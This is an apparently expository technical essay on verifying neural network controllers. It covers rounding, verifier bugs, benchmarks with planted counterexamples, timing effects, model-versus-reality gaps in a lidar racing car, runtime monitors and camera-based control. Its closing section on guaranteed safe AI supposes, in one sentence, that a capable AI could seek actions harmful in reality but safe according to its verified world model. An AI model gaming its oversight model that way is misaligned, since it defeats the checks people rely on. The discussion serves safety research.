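A margin for rounding errors must itself be proved sufficient. Jia and Rinard reject verifying robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor, and because the complete verifiers of the time ran in floating point and so gave no guarantee to start from. Exact fractions would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but the computation would probably be slow, and the result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this.

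They also suggest restricting the network's weights and activations to coarse steps. If all of them are multiples of 0.01, the exact weighted sums are multiples of 0.0001. Rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 then removes any error below 0.00005, so the verifier and the deployed program get the same result. This looks practical for controllers, which are usually small, although there is less research on training and verifying networks with this restriction than on ordinary ones.

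Verifiers have only partly adapted. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, claim floating-point soundness on a CPU but not on a GPU. The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the original limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If this output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool kept its points, but its answer did not count against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard program rounds too, so the verdict in borderline cases still depends on how that program computes the output.

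### Faults in the verifier

A verifier can also give a wrong answer because of a programming mistake. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of these results. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of trouble with an external solver. Such faults are easy to miss because a tool may also prove what others can't by being a better tool.

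In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made this kind of fault detectable by planting counterexamples in neural networks. They trained the networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs by a small margin, and to classify correctly the inputs that standard search methods try. They then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger search could find. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary problems so that developers cannot assume every property is false. It revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

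The competition has since included a version of this benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in it has a counterexample, so a claimed proof probably indicates a bug. Developers therefore know the answers in advance, which they did not with the original mixture.

In the 2026 competition, a tool lost as many points for one incorrect result as it gained for 15 correct ones. The table shows the counts for some regular-track tools.

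| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | none recorded |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | none recorded |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column overstates the number of false proofs. Agate, for instance, had a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, which is much less dangerous than declaring an unsafe network safe.

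A low count of recorded errors is also weak evidence of soundness, because the competition could catch a false proof only if some tool found a counterexample. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a proof if the sampled range looks safe, a method its developer describes as unsound. It claimed 204 proofs, yet the competition recorded only two errors of any kind. The same caution applies to Vibecheck, which came second without a recorded error. Its developers produced it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

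For closed loops, the main check on the software is whether different tools agree. The 2026 results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradicted one another, which is good evidence of correctness because the tools come from different teams and use different methods. However, no tool proved the cart-pole benchmark as specified, and only CORA proved it for a smaller initial set, so no other tool confirms that result. The repeatability evaluation by Holzinger and Ladner doesn't provide this confirmation, because it reruns each tool on independent hardware, where a programming mistake would produce the same wrong answer.

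Developers can also simulate the system and check that every run stays inside the computed bounds. ACT, another verifier in VNN-COMP, does this for networks. A run outside the bounds proves that something is wrong, but simulations may miss a fault that affects only a few states.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A proof-producing verifier returns its reasoning along with its answer, so that a much simpler program can check it. Take the earlier network for which x⁺ = 0.5x, and suppose a verifier claims that x⁺ stays below 0.6 when x starts between −1 and 1. It splits the states at x = 0, as before. On each side it assumes the opposite, that 0.5x − 0.6 ≥ 0, and derives a contradiction:

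for x from 0 to 1: (0.5x − 0.6) + 0.5(1 − x) = −0.1

for x from −1 to 0: (0.5x − 0.6) + 0.5(−x) = −0.6.

Under the assumption, every bracket is nonnegative, so neither sum can be negative. The verifier had to find the split and the multiplier 0.5, but the checker only has to add the terms in exact fractions and confirm that the two cases cover all the states. If a bug in the verifier produces a faulty proof, the checker rejects it.

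The proof grows with the number of cases. The planar quadrotor task described earlier involved 1.1 billion subproblems, and a proof in this form would need an entry for each one left after the last split. Zhou, Shen and colleagues add that existing methods for producing proofs work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof usually applies to the network in real arithmetic, so it doesn't solve the rounding problem.

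Barrier certificates are easier to check independently because the function itself is the evidence. But two checkers that receive the same wrong formula will both accept it.

Theorem provers often limit the effect of bugs by using a small trusted kernel, a short program that is the only part able to accept a statement as proved. The rest of the code, such as the search for invariants, only produces steps for the kernel to check. HHL Prover, a prover for hybrid systems, goes further by working inside Isabelle/HOL, a general proof assistant with its own kernel. It proved 49 of the 61 small design examples in the 2026 competition.

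KeYmaera X still relies on outside solvers for real arithmetic. Mitsch and colleagues report that a verified replacement is in development. Until it is ready, users could compare the answers of two solvers, but only when both can handle the problem. In tests of another prover, HHLPy, Z3 and Wolfram Engine each proved some arithmetic conditions that the other could not.

Whole-loop analysis is the most exposed to verifier faults, because its guarantee depends on thousands of set operations that nobody checks separately. A control envelope avoids relying on these operations for the plant, but checking the network still requires the kind of verifier evaluated in VNN-COMP. A run-time guard needs no network verifier, though its safe set and code still need proofs, which are usually small enough for a person or a second program to check.

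### Timing

In the 2026 closed-loop results, tools that modelled the controller's timing differently reached opposite results on a pendulum problem. The pendulum starts up to 1.175 radians from upright, and a neural controller has to bring it within one radian by 0.5 seconds and keep it there until 1 second. The controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the requirement for this sample-and-hold loop. immrax used a model in which the controller reads the state continuously, and refuted the requirement by finding a run that misses the deadline.

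Both results can be correct because they concern different loops. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difference to continuous feedback. A held command probably stays strong slightly longer as the pendulum approaches upright. The equation dy/dt = −2y shows this effect. With continuous feedback, y falls to 36.8% of its initial value in half a second. If the controller reads y every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between, y falls by a tenth between readings and reaches 34.9% in the same time. A requirement that y fall to 36% or less within half a second would therefore be met only with the held command.

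The sample-and-hold proof applies to a digital controller with a 0.05-second period. It would no longer apply if engineers shortened the period after upgrading to faster hardware, because the loop would be closer to the one that immrax refuted.

Holding a command can also make a safe system dangerous, as it did in the heated room. The barrier filter from the earlier example allows a robot to approach a wall at x = 1 with a speed of at most α(1 − x). In continuous time the robot never reaches the wall. Suppose instead that the filter updates its command every δ seconds and the network always requests full speed. The robot then moves at u = α(1 − x) until the next update, so

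1 − x⁺ = (1 − αδ)(1 − x).

With α = 2, δ = 0.6 and x = 0.8, the filter allows a speed of 0.4. In 0.6 seconds the robot travels 0.24 and reaches 1.04, past the wall. If αδ is at most 1, the right side is never negative, and the robot also stays on the safe side between updates because its speed is constant. The period can therefore be at most 0.5 seconds with α = 2 and at most 0.1 seconds with α = 10.

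This calculation still assumes that the filter computes its command instantly. If each command takes effect one period after the reading, the distance y = 1 − x follows

y(k + 1) = y(k) − αδ·y(k − 1),

and the robot is safe only if αδ is at most ¼. Take α = 2 and δ = 0.25, which is safe without the delay. Starting at rest one metre from the wall, the robot is still 1 metre away after the first period, then 0.5 metres, then at the wall, and then 0.25 metres past it. The delay halves the longest safe period twice, from 0.5 to 0.125 seconds.

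This gap most affects barrier filters and certificates proved in continuous time. Whole-loop tools usually include sample-and-hold in the model, though many treat the network's computation as instantaneous. A control envelope allows for irregular readings through its limit ε, but the proof for the braking car also assumes that a command takes effect at the moment of the reading. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds while accelerating would use up the entire 2.8-metre reserve. Another period of acceleration would then leave the car too little room to stop. Engineers therefore have to add the longest possible delay to the model and show that the software never exceeds it.

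Random testing can capture the effects of rounding and delays without a model of either, if the tests run the final program on the computer it will use in operation. The same tests in a simulator with ideal timing would miss the robot's collision with the wall.

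## Whether the model covers the physical world

A controller can run exactly as verified, with the right arithmetic and timing, and still cause a crash because the plant or its sensors do not behave as the model assumes. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) measured this gap between model and reality by verifying neural controllers for a small racing car and then using them to drive the real car.

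### A racing car in a hallway

The car is one-tenth scale and drives around a square of hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s. The controller's only sensor is a lidar, which measures how far each of its laser rays travels before hitting something. A neural network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second.

The model describes the car by its position, speed and heading, and computes the lidar readings from geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ. The reading is very sensitive to φ when the ray runs almost parallel to the wall. With d = 0.5, it is 2.88 metres at 80 degrees and 3.20 at 81, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading makes the reading uncertain by 32 centimetres. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, so the analysis has to follow both cases.

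A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, but the controllers used only 21, 41 or 61. Verisig had to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. It succeeded for seven of the twelve controllers with 21 rays, taking 42 to 115 hours of computation for each. With 41 rays it came close for one controller, finishing 98 of the 100 pieces of the starting strip. With 61 rays it proved nothing. The network took only about a tenth of the computation time, and the plant and the lidar geometry took most of the rest.

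Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in hallways with the same dimensions. They ran each of the twelve controllers ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table groups the results by the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training, DDPG or TD3.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
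| Verified, DDPG (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verified, TD3 (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Not verified, DDPG (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Not verified, TD3 (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The crashes came from the lidar, because a ray that hits a reflective surface often gives a reading as if no wall were there. In simulation, Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays around the turn and saw similar crashes. One of the verified DDPG controllers was then safe in 24% of runs, while two verified TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. The researchers could not train a controller that coped reliably with missing rays.

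The missing rays did not invalidate any of the proofs, because none of the proofs covered them. With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%, which does not show the strong correlation between verification and safe driving that Ivanov and colleagues conclude there was. When the surfaces were uncovered, a controller's training algorithm predicted its safety far better than whether it had been verified.

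### Fitting the model to recorded data

Engineers can add disturbances to the model until it covers everything the real system does. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every starting state and input, its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce. If that set avoids the unsafe states, so does the real system. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this property is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety proofs from the model to the system. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, so engineers check the model against recorded runs.

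Suppose the proof for the braking car assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s², but in recorded stops it varied between 4.6 and 5.3. Engineers can put this range into the model and repeat the proof. The longest stopping distance from 20 m/s then rises from 40 to 43.5 metres.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied this method to a car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h at different temperatures, with dry, wet and corroded discs. An ordinary model fitted to six of the stops together had squared pressure errors 8 to 16 times as large as those of models fitted to each stop separately. They instead added uncertain terms to the equations and computed the smallest ranges for those terms that let the model cover all six recordings. The resulting model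 also covered the two stops held back.

The guarantee for future stops is statistical. If engineers fit p parameters to n recorded runs, the probability that the model covers a new run is, on average over possible sets of recordings,

at least 1 − p/(n + 1).

With six parameters and six runs, the bound is only 14%. Raising it to 99.9% takes 5,999 runs. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need far more tests than their eight. The bound also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. All eight stops used the same commanded pressure, so the bound does not apply to a gentler stop.

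Conformance carries over when engineers connect models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, so they can test the brakes before the controller exists and add the network later. The statistical guarantee carries over only if the tests gave the brakes the same kinds of command as the network will. A retrained network that pumps the brakes rapidly would break this condition. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies the same kind of check to hybrid automata, with separate uncertainties for each mode and each switch.

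Bounded disturbances would not have solved the racing car's problem. To cover a ray that reads 5 metres when it should read 1, the model must allow a disturbance of 4 metres. If it allows this on every ray at any time, it includes runs in which the network receives almost no information about the walls, and no useful controller could be proved safe.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore modelled where the reflections occur. They used 115 recorded runs of the real car to train a network that predicts which rays will fail at each position and heading, and set those rays to the maximum range. They trained a second network to repair the scans before they reach the controller. They then used Verisig to prove that the car takes the turn safely under the predicted faults. For the proof, they split the starting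 strip into 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average.

This covers only the faults that the first network predicts. The version used for the proof predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans, and Waite and colleagues had no separate test data. They simulated four of the original controllers with these predicted faults and without the repair network. The controllers stayed safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of simulated runs, compared with 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of runs on the real car. There were few real runs, but if the last controller's true safe rate were 29%, it would have had only a 3% chance of crashing in all ten of its real runs. Waite and colleagues did not test the repaired system on the real car.

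### Monitoring the model during operation

Engineers can also check the model while the system runs. ModelPlex, the technique by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer that supplied the condition on the neural car controller's commands, can produce a check on the plant. This check tests whether the model permits the change between two successive readings of the state.

For the braking car, with speed v, distance d to the obstacle, acceleration a and elapsed time t, the condition is

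v⁺ = v + at, d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2, v⁺ ≥ 0, and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

The theorem prover derives this formula from the hybrid program used in the proof, so engineers do not have to write it by hand. Evaluating it takes a few arithmetic operations.

If the car brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², its speed should fall to 19.5 m/s after 0.1 seconds. If the sensor reads 19.7 m/s, the car has slowed at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, and the monitor hands control to a fallback. Real readings never match an equation exactly, so the model has to allow a range of braking forces and sensor errors to avoid constant false alarms. Prebet and colleagues let the braking force and reaction time vary in their highway proof, which they present as a basis for run-time monitoring. A monitor could also have caught the fault in their simulator, where a car sometimes sped up after a "brake" command.

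However, the alarm comes only after the model has failed, which may be too late. If the car starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, it still hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s, even though the monitor can detect the wet road within 0.1 seconds, because the fallback has the same weak brakes. The alarm is useful only if the fallback works in conditions that the model does not cover.

A monitor also needs trustworthy readings, and a sudden jump in a reading doesn't always mean that it is wrong. The racing car moves at most 24 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a ray whose measured distance jumps from 1 metre to 5 in that time could be faulty. But a ray can make the same jump when it passes a real corner, and most of the trouble occurred at corners.

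### Certificates for unknown dynamics

Some researchers try to prove safety without knowing the plant's equations beforehand. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the next state is a weighted sum of known functions, such as x₁, x₂² or sin²(x₁), with unknown weights. The list of functions, which they call a dictionary, may contain unnecessary ones but must include every function that appears in the true equations.

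A short recording then determines the weights. Suppose the dictionary contains x and x², so that x⁺ = ax + bx², and a recording shows the values 1, 0.6 and 0.336. This gives two equations:

a + b = 0.6

0.6a + 0.36b = 0.336.

The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. In general, the equations have a unique solution only if the recording has at least as many steps as the dictionary has functions and the steps are different enough.

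Wooding and colleagues train a neural barrier certificate on this recovered model and check it with an SMT solver, adding counterexamples to the training data as before. They use a version of k-induction in which B may rise by up to ε at each step but must be no higher after k steps than at the start. The conditions are

B(x) ≤ 0 on X₀ and B(x) > (k − 1)ε on U,

B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) + ε wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε,

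B(fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0,

where fᵏ means f applied k times. From a state with B ≤ 0, B can reach at most (k − 1)ε before it has to return to zero or below, so the system never enters U.

In one simulated example, with two state variables and six dictionary functions, a recording of length seven was enough. The solver rejected the first candidate certificate and accepted the second, a network with four hidden units. This certificate satisfied the conditions for k = 2 but not the ordinary one-step condition.

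The results assume recordings without noise, and small errors can matter a great deal. If the last reading in the example above were 0.346 instead of 0.336, the solution would become a ≈ 0.542 and b ≈ 0.058. From x = 6, this model moves to 5.35 and then on towards zero, while the true system moves to 6.6 and then grows without limit. A certificate for the recovered model could therefore wrongly show that a dangerous start is safe.

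A function missing from the dictionary has a similar effect, and engineers cannot detect it from a recording with no spare steps, because the equations still fit the data exactly. Wooding and colleagues point to extensions for noisy data and for missing terms of known size, but engineers then have to justify the bounds on the noise and the missing terms. All three of their examples are simulations, and none has a neural controller, which would require the dictionary to include the network's output.

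### Cameras

A lidar reading can be computed from geometry if no surface reflects the ray away from the sensor. A camera image depends on the light, the weather and every visible surface, so no usable equation predicts it. Researchers who verify camera-based controllers therefore replace the camera with something simpler.

Sydney Katz and co-authors, in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. They trained a generative network on simulated images to produce images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that account for other variation. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network that maps these inputs to a steering command, which reachability tools can analyse. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera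 may record others.

Waite and colleagues used a similar method for a simulated car climbing a hill. Their networks generated 600-pixel images from the car's position, then blurred them or changed their contrast. Using Verisig, they proved that the car reaches the top for all the tested ranges of blur and contrast, although the hardest case took about four years of total computation across many processor cores. Position estimates from the generated and original images differed by up to 5% of the track. The proof does not account for this difference, which they leave to future work.

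The other method leaves out images altogether and assumes a limit on the error of the state estimate. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the estimate as x + e, where e can take any value within fixed bounds. The controller's command is then κ(x + e), and they treat e as an opponent that always chooses the most dangerous error. The value function satisfies the same type of equation as before, with

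min over d and e of ∇V·f(x, κ(x + e), d)

in place of the earlier term in which the control was chosen to maximise safety. For simple controllers they find the worst error exactly. For neural controllers they use α,β-CROWN to bound the possible commands, which makes the result more cautious.

They tested this on a taxiing aircraft that moves at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A neural network estimates its distance p from the centreline and its heading θ from images, and the controller turns the aircraft at the rate

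u = tan(−0.013p̂ − 0.44θ̂),

where p̂ and θ̂ are the estimates. A constant heading error of 5 degrees would make the aircraft settle about 3 metres from the centreline, and an error of 17 degrees would take it off the runway.

Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. The aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% the original controller was no longer safe, but the analysis found other controller settings that were.

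The 99.68% is the probability that the error on a single image is within the bounds, not the probability of a safe journey. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error outside the bounds in 20 seconds would be 47%. One such error would rarely be dangerous, because the proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. But real errors are often not independent. A shadow or a worn marking can mislead the network for many images in a row, and simulated images may not include such features.

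In a second test, a simulated lunar rover drives in the dark while its position error grows by up to 10 centimetres per second in each direction. Lin and colleagues also tested the conventional controller that the neural one imitates, simulating 10,000 runs with random errors from each state on a grid. These runs missed many of the unsafe states that their method found, because random errors seldom combine in the most dangerous order. In a simpler rover problem, the set of states that the tool NNV identified as possibly dangerous was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs.

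The value function still needs a grid, even though these plants have only three state variables. Lin and colleagues write that assuming a bounded error loses no generality, since the bound can always be made large enough. That is true mathematically, but no controller is provably safe if the bound is large enough. Checking whether a smaller bound holds for a real camera requires data from that camera.

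### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to advanced AI in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In a control system, these correspond to the plant with its disturbances, the set of unsafe states and the verification tool.

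Critics reply that nobody can build an adequate world model. The racing car is evidence for their view, since its physics is simple and well understood, yet its model left out the reflections that caused the crashes. An AI that advises people or designs organisms acts on things that no comparable equations describe. Engineers could enlarge the model to cover what they do not know, but beyond some point they cannot prove anything useful. A capable AI might also search for actions that are harmful in reality but safe according to the model. Recorded data offer little protection, because such actions would be unlike the ones recorded.

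Supporters can answer that a world model only has to include what will happen among the possibilities it allows, without predicting which one will occur. The braking model, for example, includes every deceleration from 4.6 to 5.3 m/s². The proof's assumptions are also explicit, so other people can dispute them and monitors can check them. After the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues could identify the assumption that had failed, which is much harder with a system that has only passed tests. AI may also make detailed models easier to write, and engineers could begin with narrow tasks and stop the system whenever observations fall outside what the model allows.

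The evidence favours supporters when a machine's physics is known and engineers can measure its operating conditions, as with brakes. The statistical guarantees are still weak even for these machines. The critics' objection stands for AI that acts mainly through people, because none of the methods above supplies a model to start from.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was for AI to help experts write world models and specifications, and for teams to try them in areas such as electricity grids. Success with grids would show that the method can work at a useful scale, but it would not answer the objection about people and organisms, because grid engineers already have good equations for much of their system.
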